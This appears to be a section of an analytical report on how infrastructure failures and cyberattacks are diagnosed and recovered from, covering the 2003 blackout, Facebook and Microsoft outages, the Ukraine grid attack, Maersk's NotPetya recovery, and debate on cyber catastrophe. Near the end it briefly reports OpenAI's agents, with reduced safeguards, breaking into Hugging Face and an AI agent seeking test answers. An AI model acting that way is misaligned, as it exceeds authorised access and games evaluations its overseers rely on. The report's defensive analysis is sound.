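Operators should not always act on the more likely explanation, however. Suppose that restarting a system that an intruder controls would cost $5 million, while isolating one with an ordinary fault would waste $200,000. Isolation then has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of an attack is above about 4 per cent. Operators should therefore restart the system if the probability is 2 per cent but isolate it if the probability is 11 per cent, even though an ordinary fault is still the more likely explanation.

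Isolation can be much more expensive than this. The FAA lost little by disconnecting two remote sites, but disconnecting the whole network would have left controllers without radar while 3,500 aircraft were in the air. If isolating a system during an accident would cost $20 million and restarting it during an attack would cost $5 million, operators should isolate it only when an attack is more than 80 per cent likely.

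More seriously, attackers can exploit the assumption that a fault is accidental. Someone who controls the floodgate's sensor readings can make them drift slowly, as an ageing sensor's might, and then correct them for a while after the technician's visit. The cleaning test would then wrongly suggest an accident. An attacker can also delete logs or strike during scheduled maintenance, when operators expect problems.

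In the Clayton County example, operators who did not see the warning sign would lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 30 to 16 per cent. But if attackers had learned to hide the sign so that it appeared in only 10 per cent of attacks, the same rate as in accidents, its absence would not help distinguish the two, and the correct figure would still be 30 per cent. Attackers can also exploit automatic responses to warning signs. If a plant disconnects itself whenever a particular alarm goes off, an attacker can stop it just by setting off the alarm.

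Operators can make forgery harder by using evidence that the suspected intruder cannot reach. They can read a gauge in person, or compare the sensor with another one upstream on a separate network. The system can also copy its logs, as it writes them, to a computer that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. An attacker would then have to falsify several records consistently, which the Triton attackers failed to do even with three processors inside one controller.

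Operators can therefore sensibly guess that the cause is an accident, provided that their first steps would also be safe in an attack. For example, they can save a copy of a computer's memory before restarting it, and disconnect only the smallest part of the network that will stop the trouble. In some emergencies there is no time even for this. Controllers who are losing radar contact with aircraft have to restore it however they can.

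## Why is it hard to regain control once it is lost?

Removing the fault that started a failure often does not end the failure. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but people spent days repairing the crashed computers by hand. By the time engineers find the original fault, the failure may have disabled their alarms or repair tools, or used up their spare capacity.

### Alarms that failed silently

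On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived, and some places had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines in 36 minutes. Each line shut down because it touched a tree that had grown too close, even though it was carrying a safe amount of current. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines.

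Grid operators cannot watch every reading at once, so they rely on software that sounds an alarm when a line disconnects or a voltage leaves its normal range. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing a single event. Nothing warned the operators, because the company had no alarm for a failure of the alarm software. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct readings. The operators could have checked these screen by screen, but they had no reason to, since the absence of alarms normally meant that the grid was working properly.

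| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's staff made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Nobody notices |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phones about a line that disconnected and reconnected | The operator has no alarm for it and dismisses the report |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and a backup takes over | A computer engineer gets an automatic page, but the control room hears nothing |
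| 14:54 | The backup server fails | The computer staff start work, again without telling the control room |
| 15:05 | The first line touches a tree | No alarm sounds |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restart the main server | They believe they have solved the problem, but the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more lines touch trees | Callers describe trouble that the operators do not recognise |
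| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working | They discuss a full restart and decide against it |

The backup server lasted only 13 minutes because it took over the alarm software in its stalled state. A second server would have helped if the first machine had broken, but here both machines ran the same frozen program. Some of the control room's paper charts were also misleading. After they stopped working, the paper kept moving while the pens stayed at the last valid reading, so the charts showed a steady line.

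The trouble grew slowly for almost two hours. Then another major line shut down just before 16:06, and about six minutes later the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands. The operators had plenty of time to act only during the slow phase, when they could not see that they needed to.

The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the alarm fault as buried in about four million lines of code. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, including the failure to keep trees away from the lines, rather than to events such as "the alarm processor failed". This is right about responsibility, since trimmed trees would have kept the lines working that afternoon with or without alarms. But the alarm failure still explains why the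 operators did not respond once the lines began to fail.

The task force's interim report found no evidence of sabotage, according to IT World Canada, but a saboteur would have had good reason to attack the same program.

### Repair tools that needed the broken network

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers knew at once that something was wrong, but they could not reach the equipment they had to repair. During routine maintenance, someone had issued a command to measure the spare capacity of the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug (Facebook, 2021).

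A safety mechanism then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. If one of these sites cannot reach the data centres, it stops advertising its DNS servers to the rest of the internet. This is useful when one site has a bad connection, because users can go to another. But when the backbone went down, no site could reach the data centres, so they all stopped advertising their DNS servers. Other computers on the internet could no longer find the servers, even though they were still running.

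Many of the engineers' tools depended on the same DNS service and stopped working. Facebook also had a separate emergency route into its network, but that was down as well, and the company did not say why. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, which are hard to enter by design. Once inside, the engineers found the routers difficult to modify, because Facebook had chosen hardware that resists tampering. At the company's offices, employees' digital badges stopped opening doors, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021). ThousandEyes, which measures internet performance, said the outage lasted more than seven hours.

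Facebook considered better security on ordinary days worth the delay. That may well be right, since intruders constantly try to get into such a company and it very rarely loses its whole backbone. But a company can avoid some of the delay by listing everything a repair would need, such as passwords, door locks, telephone numbers and instructions, and checking which of these would still work with the network down. For example, staff cannot read an emergency telephone list during the outage if the only copy is in the email system.

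### Restarting a system that people are waiting for

Facebook's engineers also raised the load gradually when they switched the services back on. Individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return of all the traffic could have damaged electrical equipment or caused new crashes. The services came back without another major failure.

Microsoft had much more trouble with this in November 2026. Microsoft 365 users reach their email and documents through gateway servers, which accept each connection and pass it to the right service. The latent defect from the July update was in these servers. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* describes the defect as lock contention, in which many tasks queue for one shared resource and work stalls.

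Two ordinary events exposed the defect on 12 November. At 01:07 UTC, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's program for chats and meetings, moved automatically from one gateway system to another that also carried Exchange Online, the email service. An unrelated problem the day before had already taken nearly 14 per cent of the second gateway's capacity out of service, so each remaining server had to carry about 16 per cent more than its usual share, even without the traffic from Teams.

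The servers handled the traffic for 15 hours. When North American use reached its daily peak, some of them stopped responding, and the traffic redirected from them brought down others. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding. If all the original traffic had been spread evenly over the remaining 20 per cent, each server would have received five times its normal share.

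The 80 per cent figure may not be global. El Cronista (2026), summarising Microsoft's final incident report, applies it to servers in North America, but an earlier summary by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna seemed to apply it to the entire fleet. Microsoft divides its gateway into thousands of separate units so that a failure in one should not spread to others. These divisions did not contain the failure because of what Lamanna called a separate issue, which he did not identify.

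Engineers began with the wrong diagnosis. Microsoft's first public updates blamed "elevated load", and only at 19:20, three hours into the outage, did the company establish that traffic had not risen. The servers were struggling because so many others were missing. Each one then needed a repair in five steps:

1. Take the server out of service.
2. Restart it, because it had frozen.
3. Install the corrected code.
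4. Restart it again to make the correction take effect.
5. Return it to the group of working servers.

The last step, returning repaired servers to service, was the hardest. Repaired servers often stopped responding again under the requests that had built up while they were offline. Email made this worse because other companies' mail servers kept trying to deliver the same messages (Outlook India, *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours*). Microsoft's automated recovery tools were not built for such a broad failure. Engineers limited traffic, added machines and repaired servers in large groups, sometimes more than half a region at a time (Mint, 2026).

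The size of the groups matters. Suppose, for example, that the servers normally run at 60 per cent of capacity. If only 20 per cent of them are working and all the users return, each server gets three times the work it can handle. The engineers must either turn most users away or wait until at least 60 per cent of the servers are ready. Even when every server is back, only 40 per cent of the capacity is free for old work, so clearing the day's whole backlog would take another 36 hours. In practice much of the backlog disappears because people give up, though mail servers keep retrying for much longer.

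On the morning of 13 November, Microsoft reversed the faulty change on part of its capacity. The main outage ended at 16:10 UTC, after 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to International Business Times. Microsoft had extended how long it would retry messages from 24 hours to 48, and it found no permanently lost business email. It now plans to make its failure zones smaller and change how it redistributes traffic, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled into a global Outlook* (2026).

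### Ukraine's broken links

In the Facebook and Microsoft outages, the equipment survived and engineers only had to reach it or restart it. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and destroyed some of the equipment that the electricity companies would have used to restore it. The American government attributed the attack to Russian state actors in a 2021 update to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

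The attackers struck three regional companies within half an hour. They used stolen passwords and the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers at the substations, as an operator might have done, so they did not need a software vulnerability to cause the blackout. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) suggests that the companies were attractive targets because their networks were automated enough for someone to open many breakers remotely.

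An operator who regained control of the screen could have used it to close the breakers again. To prevent this, the attackers wiped computers in the control centres and damaged small converters that connect older substation equipment to a modern network. They overwrote the converters' firmware, the built-in software that a converter needs to start, with random code. The companies could not repair the damaged converters by sending new software, because the converters could no longer start and receive it.

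The companies instead sent technicians to the substations to operate the breakers by hand. One of the three, Kyivoblenergo, had lost 30 substations and reported a three-hour outage. The longest outages lasted about six hours, according to SEL, which makes equipment that protects power lines.

This method depends on having enough people nearby. If each of 30 substations takes an hour, including the drive, ten crews can finish in three hours, but two crews need 15. It also worked because the attackers had damaged the communication links but not the breakers or transformers. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because few of the country's customers lost power, and only for hours. They thought the affected companies would probably rate it as high or critical.

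### What can be trusted after an intrusion?

After an intrusion, equipment that still seems to work may be a greater problem than wiped computers and dead converters, which are obviously broken. An intruder who has been inside for months may have copied every password and created new accounts, and even the oldest backup may date from after the break-in. SANS and E-ISAC estimated that weaknesses in the Ukrainian companies' networks could have let the attackers stay for six months or more before the blackout. If they did, a company that kept only 30 days of backups would have had none from before the break-in.

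Reinstalling the software is the obvious remedy, but the tools that build or install it could be corrupt too. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, took this problem to its limit in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example used a compiler, which turns source code into a running program. Compilers are programs too, and programmers often use an existing version of a compiler to build the next one. Thompson described an attack that takes advantage of this:

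1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it builds the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler builds a new version of itself, it adds both changes to that version.
3. The attacker builds this compiler once, then deletes both changes from its source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the compiler or the password program will find nothing wrong. But the corrupt compiler will put the secret password into every new copy of the password program, and both changes into every new compiler. Rebuilding everything from clean source code does not help, because the corrupt compiler does the rebuilding. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code will protect someone who uses untrusted code to process it.

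David A. Wheeler later developed a test that can help detect a corrupted compiler by using a second, independent one. The investigator builds the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to build the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been corrupted, the final program should match, bit for bit, the one the suspect compiler produces from that source code. To pass the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. The test works only if the same source code always produces exactly the same program and the source code itself contains no malicious code. It uses the same idea as checking a suspect sensor against another on a separate network.

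Most intruders don't need an attack as elaborate as Thompson's because a stolen password is enough. But a company recovering from an intrusion faces a simpler form of the same problem, because it needs something it can trust before it can make anything else trustworthy.

The shipping company Maersk nearly had no clean copy from which to rebuild its network after NotPetya reached it in June 2017. According to Andy Greenberg's article in *Wired*, the company set up a recovery centre in Maidenhead, England, where it banned any computer that staff had used before the attack, in case it infected the new systems. Maersk had backups of most of its individual servers, between three and seven days old, but could find no backup of its domain controllers, the servers that hold the list of users and control what each user can open. Without the domain controllers, the other backups were of little use.

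Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, which constantly copied their data to one another so that any one could replace any other. This protected the company only if they did not all fail together, and NotPetya had wiped every one it could reach. After a frantic search, staff found one intact controller in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware arrived.

The connection from Ghana was too slow for sending several hundred gigabytes to England, and nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa. One employee flew to Nigeria with the data on a hard drive and gave it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London. An accident had saved Maersk from part of an attack. A company can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a recent copy of its data disconnected from its network and testing whether it can rebuild from that copy.

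Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman at the time, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Greenberg found that the full recovery took longer, and that some staff worked day and night on the software for close to two months.

### Systems with no off switch

Many critical systems do harm if they stop, so their operators cannot turn them off while they work out what is wrong, as the owner of a personal computer can. A chemical plant can often be shut down because it has a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without harming anyone. In the Triton attack, the Saudi plant's safety system twice put the plant into such a state.

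An aircraft in flight has to stay under control until it lands. During the ground stop of November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration could keep aircraft from taking off, but controllers still had to guide the 3,500 already in the air. A hospital can postpone a routine operation but cannot switch off its ventilators while someone repairs the network. When Microsoft's email failed that same week, some British hospitals cancelled operations and urgent cancer referrals were delayed, International Business Times reports.

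A power grid is hard to shut down safely and hard to restart. Generators have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using at every moment. If a large part of the grid disconnects suddenly, the imbalance can damage generators or force them to shut down. A nuclear reactor still needs power for cooling after it has shut down. Many power stations also need outside electricity to run their pumps and fans before they can restart, so operators have to begin with the few stations that can start alone, a procedure known as a black start, and reconnect customers in small groups. Demand can be higher than before the failure, because refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours all start at once.

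FirstEnergy's staff faced a small version of this problem at 15:42 on the day of the 2003 blackout. Only a full restart of the control system would have brought the alarms back. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart. Their caution was understandable. Restarting would have been safer earlier, but nobody knew then that it was needed.

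Operators may still be able to shut down part of a system. FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its network in the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Investigators estimated that it would have had to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 41 times as much. Counting only megawatts, and assuming outages of equal length, the smaller outage would have been worthwhile if the chance of the larger one was above about 2.4 per cent.

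The decision would still have been difficult, because an operator would have had to cut off a large part of a city on a hot afternoon with no alarm to justify it. If it had worked, the public would have seen only the blackout that the operator caused. Utilities can make this easier by agreeing in advance when an operator must disconnect customers, or by installing equipment that does it automatically, though an attacker might deliberately trigger that equipment.

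### Operators out of practice

Several of these recoveries depended on people doing work that machines normally did. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people may do this work badly. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, yet they leave operators the tasks they could not automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over is often the hardest job in the plant, and automation removes the daily practice that would prepare operators for it.

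Control is hard to regain partly because physical skills fade without use. Bainbridge was at least as concerned about operators' knowledge of the current state of the process. An operator who has been running a process by hand knows how it has behaved over the last hour and what it is likely to do next, but one who has only been watching has to work this out during the emergency. Bainbridge noted that process plant operators came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they took over.

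Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but she asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working. Twenty years after her paper, FirstEnergy's operators went well over an hour without noticing that theirs had.

More reliable automation makes the problem worse. Suppose operators have to take over once in 20 years on average, and each works at the plant for ten years. If these emergencies come at random, about 61 per cent of operators will never face one. If better equipment reduces the rate to once in a century, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

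Later evidence supports her concern about knowledge more strongly than her concern about physical skill. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small and its participants were experienced professionals, so it may understate the problem for people who learned their work after automation arrived.

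The recoveries show that manual fallback can work. Ukrainian technicians restored power by hand within hours. Snabe said that Maersk's volume of business fell by only 20 per cent during the ten days of rebuilding because employees did so much of the work manually. He had an incentive to praise his staff's resilience, and some of Maersk's port terminals stopped, but the company kept moving goods. In November 2026, NHS staff used paper records when they lost Microsoft 365.

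In these examples, the work could wait for people, which may not be true elsewhere. A substation breaker stays in position until a technician arrives, and a paper shipping order is slow but still valid. Manual work is much less useful when events move faster than people can. In 2003, nobody could have switched lines by hand quickly enough to stop the final six minutes of the cascade. Manual fallback also requires equipment that people can still operate. If a company replaces its hand-operated breakers with ones that respond only to network commands, its technicians may be unable to operate them when they arrive.

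Regular drills give engineers the practice they otherwise lack. Facebook runs what it calls storm exercises, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to test how everything else responds. The company says these exercises gave its engineers the experience to raise the load safely during the 2021 restart. This is the company's own judgement, but it is consistent with the fact that no further major failures occurred as the systems came back.

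Facebook had never practised losing its whole backbone, however, and its drills seem to have helped more with the restart than with getting into the buildings. A drill can include only failures that somebody has imagined. Bainbridge made a similar point about simulators, which cannot reproduce unknown faults, and recommended teaching operators general strategies instead of fixed responses. An exercise that disconnects a real data centre can also cause a real outage. A hospital could practise with paper records in one ward for an afternoon before trying it everywhere.

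### Repairing a system while an opponent watches

Most of these obstacles can follow either an accident or an attack, but only an attacker can see one repair succeed and try to defeat the next. When engineers restored Microsoft's servers, waiting traffic kept making them fail again, but it behaved in much the same way each time. Once the engineers understood this, they could limit the traffic and bring the servers back in larger groups.

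The same Facebook outage could have started with an attack. Johnny Young, a security specialist formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that, based on Facebook's account of the outage, an intruder could have taken down the company's entire network with a single router command. Facebook's engineers restored the backbone soon after they reached the equipment and confirmed the problem. If an intruder had issued the command, the engineers would also have needed to find out how the intruder got in and whether anyone could issue it again.

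Engineers therefore have to choose whether to restore the system first or remove the intruder's access first. Suppose that a repair takes two days and that, while the intruder still has access, there is a 50 per cent chance after each repair that the intruder brings the system down again. Engineers will then need two repairs on average, or four days of outage. Now suppose that they spend an extra day on each repair removing the intruder's access, which cuts that chance to 10 per cent. Each repair takes three days, but they need only about 1.1 repairs on average, or about 3.3 days of outage.

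In this example, the extra day is worthwhile if there was an intruder, but after an accident it only lengthens the outage from two days to three. A hospital may be unable to wait that extra day, even when waiting would shorten the total outage. It might restore its most urgent services on a small separate network and leave the rest switched off until investigators finish.

Attackers can also plan in advance to obstruct repairs. In Ukraine, they put most of their effort into stopping the power companies from switching the electricity back on, according to ISA (2017), an association of automation engineers. They remotely switched off the backup power for the companies' server room and telephone system. They also flooded call centres with thousands of calls, so customers could not report which areas had no electricity. An accident could cause any one of these failures, but it would rarely cause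 all of them just when operators most needed the equipment.

Recovery also took longer than the quick return of electricity suggested. Customers had power again within hours, but two months later all the affected companies were still running under constraints, according to ICS-CERT (2016), the American government's response team for industrial control systems.

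## Could such a combination cause a catastrophe, and which designs would limit it?

A catastrophe, as defined earlier, is harm that is large, spreads across many users or sites, and cannot be quickly reversed. None of the cases so far clearly meets all three conditions. The 2003 blackout ended within days. NotPetya came closest, because some companies needed weeks to rebuild their networks, but many of them kept trading in the meantime. Engineers, officials and historians have argued for about thirty years over whether something much worse is likely.

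### Perrow's forecast

In the draft article *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2008) applied his theory of normal accidents to software. He conceded that software failures had not yet caused a catastrophe. A Canadian survey had found 347 failures in critical infrastructure from 1994 to 2005, or about 29 a year, most of them unintentional. They had disrupted airports, hospitals and banks but had not set off any explosive or toxic substances.

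Perrow thought a software failure might kill 1,000 people or more within five or ten years. Perrow (2011), the published version, repeated this forecast, and the ten years ended in 2021. No single software failure is known to have killed that many people. The nearest well-documented case may be the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor and contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

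He also argued that bad code seldom causes a disaster by itself, and that mistakes in specification and management usually matter more. In September 1991, for example, AT&T tried to switch a New York telephone centre to its own generators during a heat wave. A wrongly set protective device made the changeover fail, and batteries took over. Some alarms were not working, and the employees who monitored the power were away at a class about a new alarm system. When the batteries ran down, air traffic controllers lost contact with pilots, and airlines cancelled more than 400 flights. This part of the argument has held up well, since the FAA's ground stop in 2026 and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face both involved people who missed or overrode a warning.

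Perrow's main claim was that faulty code is most dangerous inside an integrated system. In such a system, any part may depend on any other, so an intruder who gets into one program can more easily reach the kernel. In a modular system, the parts of each module depend closely on one another, but the modules communicate only through narrow, defined interfaces. Perrow blamed Microsoft in particular, which he said had built Windows as an integrated system to keep out competitors.

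Perrow's evidence for this was indirect, and he admitted that he could not prove his claim about insecure software. Alan MacCormack and colleagues had measured how far a change in one component of a program spreads to the others. They found that changes spread less in open-source programs, which scattered contributors write in pieces, than in similar programs written by a single team. But they measured design changes rather than attacks, and they could not examine the Windows kernel.

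Later events support part of Perrow's argument. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed whole computers because the program that read it ran in the kernel. But open-source software has the problem too. The urgent PHP fixes of 2026 affected many organisations because so many websites use PHP. Microsoft 365's gateway was divided into thousands of separate units, but they all contained the same defect. Perrow's theory explains how trouble spreads from one part to the next better than it explains how the same fault can appear everywhere at once.

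Perrow also asked why the dominance of Windows had not done far more damage. He answered that the operating system is only one part of a larger system, and that users have millions of different combinations of networks, firewalls and servers. He expected cloud computing to help by weakening Microsoft's monopoly, but cloud computing has also created new shared suppliers, such as Cloudflare.

### The case for worry

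The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) sets out three scenarios for how AI might change cyber risk to the financial system, and shared suppliers are central to its warning. In the best scenario, banks and suppliers fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them, but constant patching still causes outages. In the middle scenario, large banks defend themselves well, but an attack on a smaller shared supplier, or a precautionary shutdown there, disrupts many firms at once. In the worst, attackers quickly gain access to better AI, and the backlog of known but unfixed weaknesses rises sharply. The same weakness may then let attackers into several firms at once, and suppliers may be unable to help all their customers.

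Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, wrote in a letter to Parliament that the growing volume of fixes could create systemic risk even without malicious use, because hurried changes cause errors across connected systems.

Simultaneous failures are worse than the same number of separate ones because repairers are scarce. Suppose that 20 plants each need a specialist team for a week, and the country has four teams. If the plants fail at different times of the year, each is working again after a week. If an attacker disables all 20 on the same day, the last four are out of service for five weeks. A hospital or waterworks that can manage without its plant for one week may not manage for five.

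Nobody has good data on how far a single attack could spread, so the reinsurer Munich Re and the analytics company CyberCube asked 93 security experts (Munich Re, *Key insights into systemic cyber risk*). The experts thought a major malware outbreak could affect 25 per cent of the world's systems and completely compromise about 15 per cent, and they saw no plausible case in which it would affect more than half (Araullo, 2025, *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model*). These estimates are opinions, but they suggest that even people who take the danger seriously expect much of the world's equipment to keep working.

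### Putting a price on it

The insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major payment system and estimated the global loss at $3.5 trillion over five years. According to the Lloyd's report *Counting the economic cost*, the damage would spread because shops, supply chains and infrastructure cannot operate normally without payments, and because consumers would lose confidence.

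The $3.5 trillion estimate is a weighted average of three cases, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion according to Professional Security. Since the average is so close to the bottom of that range, the most extreme case can have a weight of no more than about 9 per cent. Spread over five years, the average loss is $700 billion a year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of world output. The figure assumes that the attack succeeds and does not account for how likely that is. Lloyd's, whose members sell insurance against such attacks, acknowledges that they "have never been seen", according to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

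A second model gives much smaller losses. In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling describes applying it with two colleagues to six scenarios for the United States. The model starts with the share of each industry's output that an attack stops, then calculates how the shortage affects the industries that depend on that output as each industry gradually recovers.

| Scenario | Estimated US loss ($ billion) |
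|---|---|
| Attackers hold industrial control systems to ransom | 11.6 to 34.8 |
| A major cloud provider fails | 0.54 to 1.26 |
| Hospitals lose records and diagnostic systems | 6.2 to 62.1 |
| City government systems fail | 23.3 |
| Internet backbone providers fail | 1.5 |
| A coordinated attack hits several sectors | 24.2 to 47.1 |

The largest figure, $62 billion, is about 0.3 per cent of American GDP and half the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Eling concludes that insurers could cover such losses in principle.

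The two models are hard to compare, since one covers 107 countries for five years and the other covers one country. The results also depend heavily on how fast the victims recover. If an industry that produces $1 billion a day loses 40 per cent of its output and recovers steadily over two weeks, it loses $2.8 billion. If recovery takes 20 weeks, it loses $28 billion. In Eling's model, hospitals recover in two to three weeks and internet providers in about one. If attackers also destroyed the means of repair, as they did in Ukraine, his estimates would be too low. NotPetya cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, several times his highest figure for a cloud failure in the United States.

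### Decades of predicted doom

Sceptics point out that experts have been predicting a cyber catastrophe since the 1990s. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) collects examples. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler predicted that terrorists or hostile states could shut down the American banking system from abroad. After attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic in 2007, the speaker of the country's parliament compared the event to a nuclear explosion. A scientist at NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia later described the attack's immediate effects as minimal or nonexistent.

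*Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (CSIS, 2020), by the American security analyst James Lewis, explains why the predictions failed. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker must either disable a few central targets, such as a power grid, or hit many smaller ones at once, and both take planning and skill. Criminals would earn little from mass destruction. Russia and China could do serious damage, but they would risk massive retaliation. Physical limits also make attacks harder. Poisoning a large river, for example, would take more chemicals than most water companies keep, and the water would dilute them.

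His claim that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack is out of date. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that an attack on its blood-testing supplier the year before had contributed to a patient's death. Lewis also wrote that no one died in the 2003 blackout, but the public health researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated about 90 additional deaths in New York City alone. Most were not obvious accidents, and the researchers found them only by comparing death rates. A failure could therefore kill many people without looking like a disaster at the time.

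The long record without a catastrophe is good evidence against frequent catastrophes but weak evidence against rare ones. If catastrophes came at random once in ten years on average, the chance of seeing none in 30 years would be only 5 per cent. If they came once in 30 years on average, the chance would be 37 per cent. The record is also a poor guide to the next decade if attackers' tools are changing quickly.

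Lawson instead supposes, for the sake of argument, that attackers could destroy a lot of infrastructure, and asks whether society would then collapse. In 1925 the military writer B.H. Liddell Hart argued that a modern state was so interdependent that a sudden attack from the air could paralyse it. The bombing of the Second World War tested this idea, and CSIS reports that resistance hardened and factories resumed production. According to a briefing from the Mercatus Center, an American research institute, research on disasters also finds that people usually behave rationally and rarely panic or loot.

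This is strong evidence that societies survive heavy damage, but not that the damage will be small, since the bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. Improvisation also depends on what people have to work with. Maersk's staff could use paper in place of computers, but nobody can build a makeshift large transformer.

### What 2026 changes

Lewis's argument about skill is weaker than it was in 2020. In July 2026 the Bank of England still judged that the most advanced AI models struggled to operate reliably, persistently and covertly outside tests, though it warned that these limits might not last. Bailey repeated the judgement on 9 July, two days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those agents had reduced safeguards and a large company's computing power, which most criminals lack. But the Bank cites evidence that freely downloadable models may be only four to eight months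 behind the best closed ones.

The argument about motive is also incomplete. Fear of retaliation may restrain Russia or China, but it cannot prevent an accident or stop an AI agent looking for test answers. It also does little to stop a government's attack from spreading further than planned.

The attacks on American water utilities show that hitting many sites within days no longer takes much sophistication, since weak or missing passwords may have been enough to let the attackers in. But there is no public evidence that these attacks caused lasting destruction. The British generator and the FAA's network were also working again within days.

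The events of 2026 therefore make widespread disruption more likely, but they add little evidence that it would last. The most plausible routes to a catastrophe, both of which designers can limit, are an attack or fault that damages slow-to-replace equipment at many sites at once, and one that keeps hospitals and water supplies out of action for longer than people can improvise.

### Modules with different weaknesses

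Sceptics and worriers largely agree on the first remedy. Lawson recommends resilience and decentralisation, which is close to Perrow's advice to build modular systems.

Perrow gives the example of the medical records system at the US Veterans Administration. While it was still decentralised, it kept working after Hurricane Katrina even though local facilities were out of action, and staff could still open the records of more than 40,000 displaced veterans. The agency then began to centralise it, and in August 2007 one failure took down 17 medical facilities for a day. This is only one comparison, and a hurricane affects a system differently from an operator's mistake, but it shows that a modular design can keep records available when local facilities fail.

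Modules help most if they do not share a weakness. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers in ten equal sections, and an intruder in one section has a 10 per cent chance of crossing into each of the other nine. On average the intruder reaches 190 computers, instead of all 1,000 on an undivided network. If the nine boundaries fail independently, the chance of losing everything is one in a billion. If all nine instead use the same firewall, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the intruder has an exploit for it, the chance of losing everything rises to 10 per cent. An owner who looked only at the average loss would miss this, because the average is still 190.

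Perrow accepts that integrated systems are often cheaper and faster to build. A modular system needs interfaces between its parts and duplicates equipment that an integrated system could share. It may also be less convenient, because managers like to see data from the whole company on one screen.

### Keeping safety separate from control

The most important boundary in a hazardous plant is between the ordinary controls and the safety instrumented system. Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb (2022) argue in *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security* that the two should share nothing, with each having its own power supply, cables, sensors, valves, processor and memory.

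Manufacturers increasingly sell designs in which the control and safety systems are less separate. Some connect two independent systems so that operators can see both on one display. Others build both systems with similar hardware and software. The most integrated products put control and safety in a single device. Customers then need only one stock of spare parts and one training course, and can hold one supplier responsible if something goes wrong.

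The manufacturers reply that the device divides its memory to keep the safety program apart from the control program, and that independent bodies have certified the result. Donnelly and colleagues answer that the two programs still share the memory chip, and that a flaw in the software that divides it could affect both. They also doubt the general quality of such software. In a 2018 survey of 1,703 engineers who design embedded systems, 43 per cent did not use regular code reviews and 41 per cent did not retest old functions after a change. But the survey covered many industries, so it is weak evidence about the makers of certified safety controllers.

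Their paper has no accident statistics comparing separate and combined systems. The case for separation rests on the reasoning behind the pressure vessel example, in which one intrusion removed every layer of protection. At a plant where an accident could kill people, that reasoning probably justifies the cost of a second set of sensors and valves. A combined device may be acceptable where the worst result is a spoiled batch.

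### Systems that tolerate a lying computer

A safety system can shut a chemical plant down, but a power grid's control centre has to keep working. One way to keep it running is to run copies of the control software on several computers and have them vote. If one of three copies breaks and sends every computer the same wrong answer, the other two can outvote it. A copy controlled by an attacker is harder to handle because it can send different answers to different computers.

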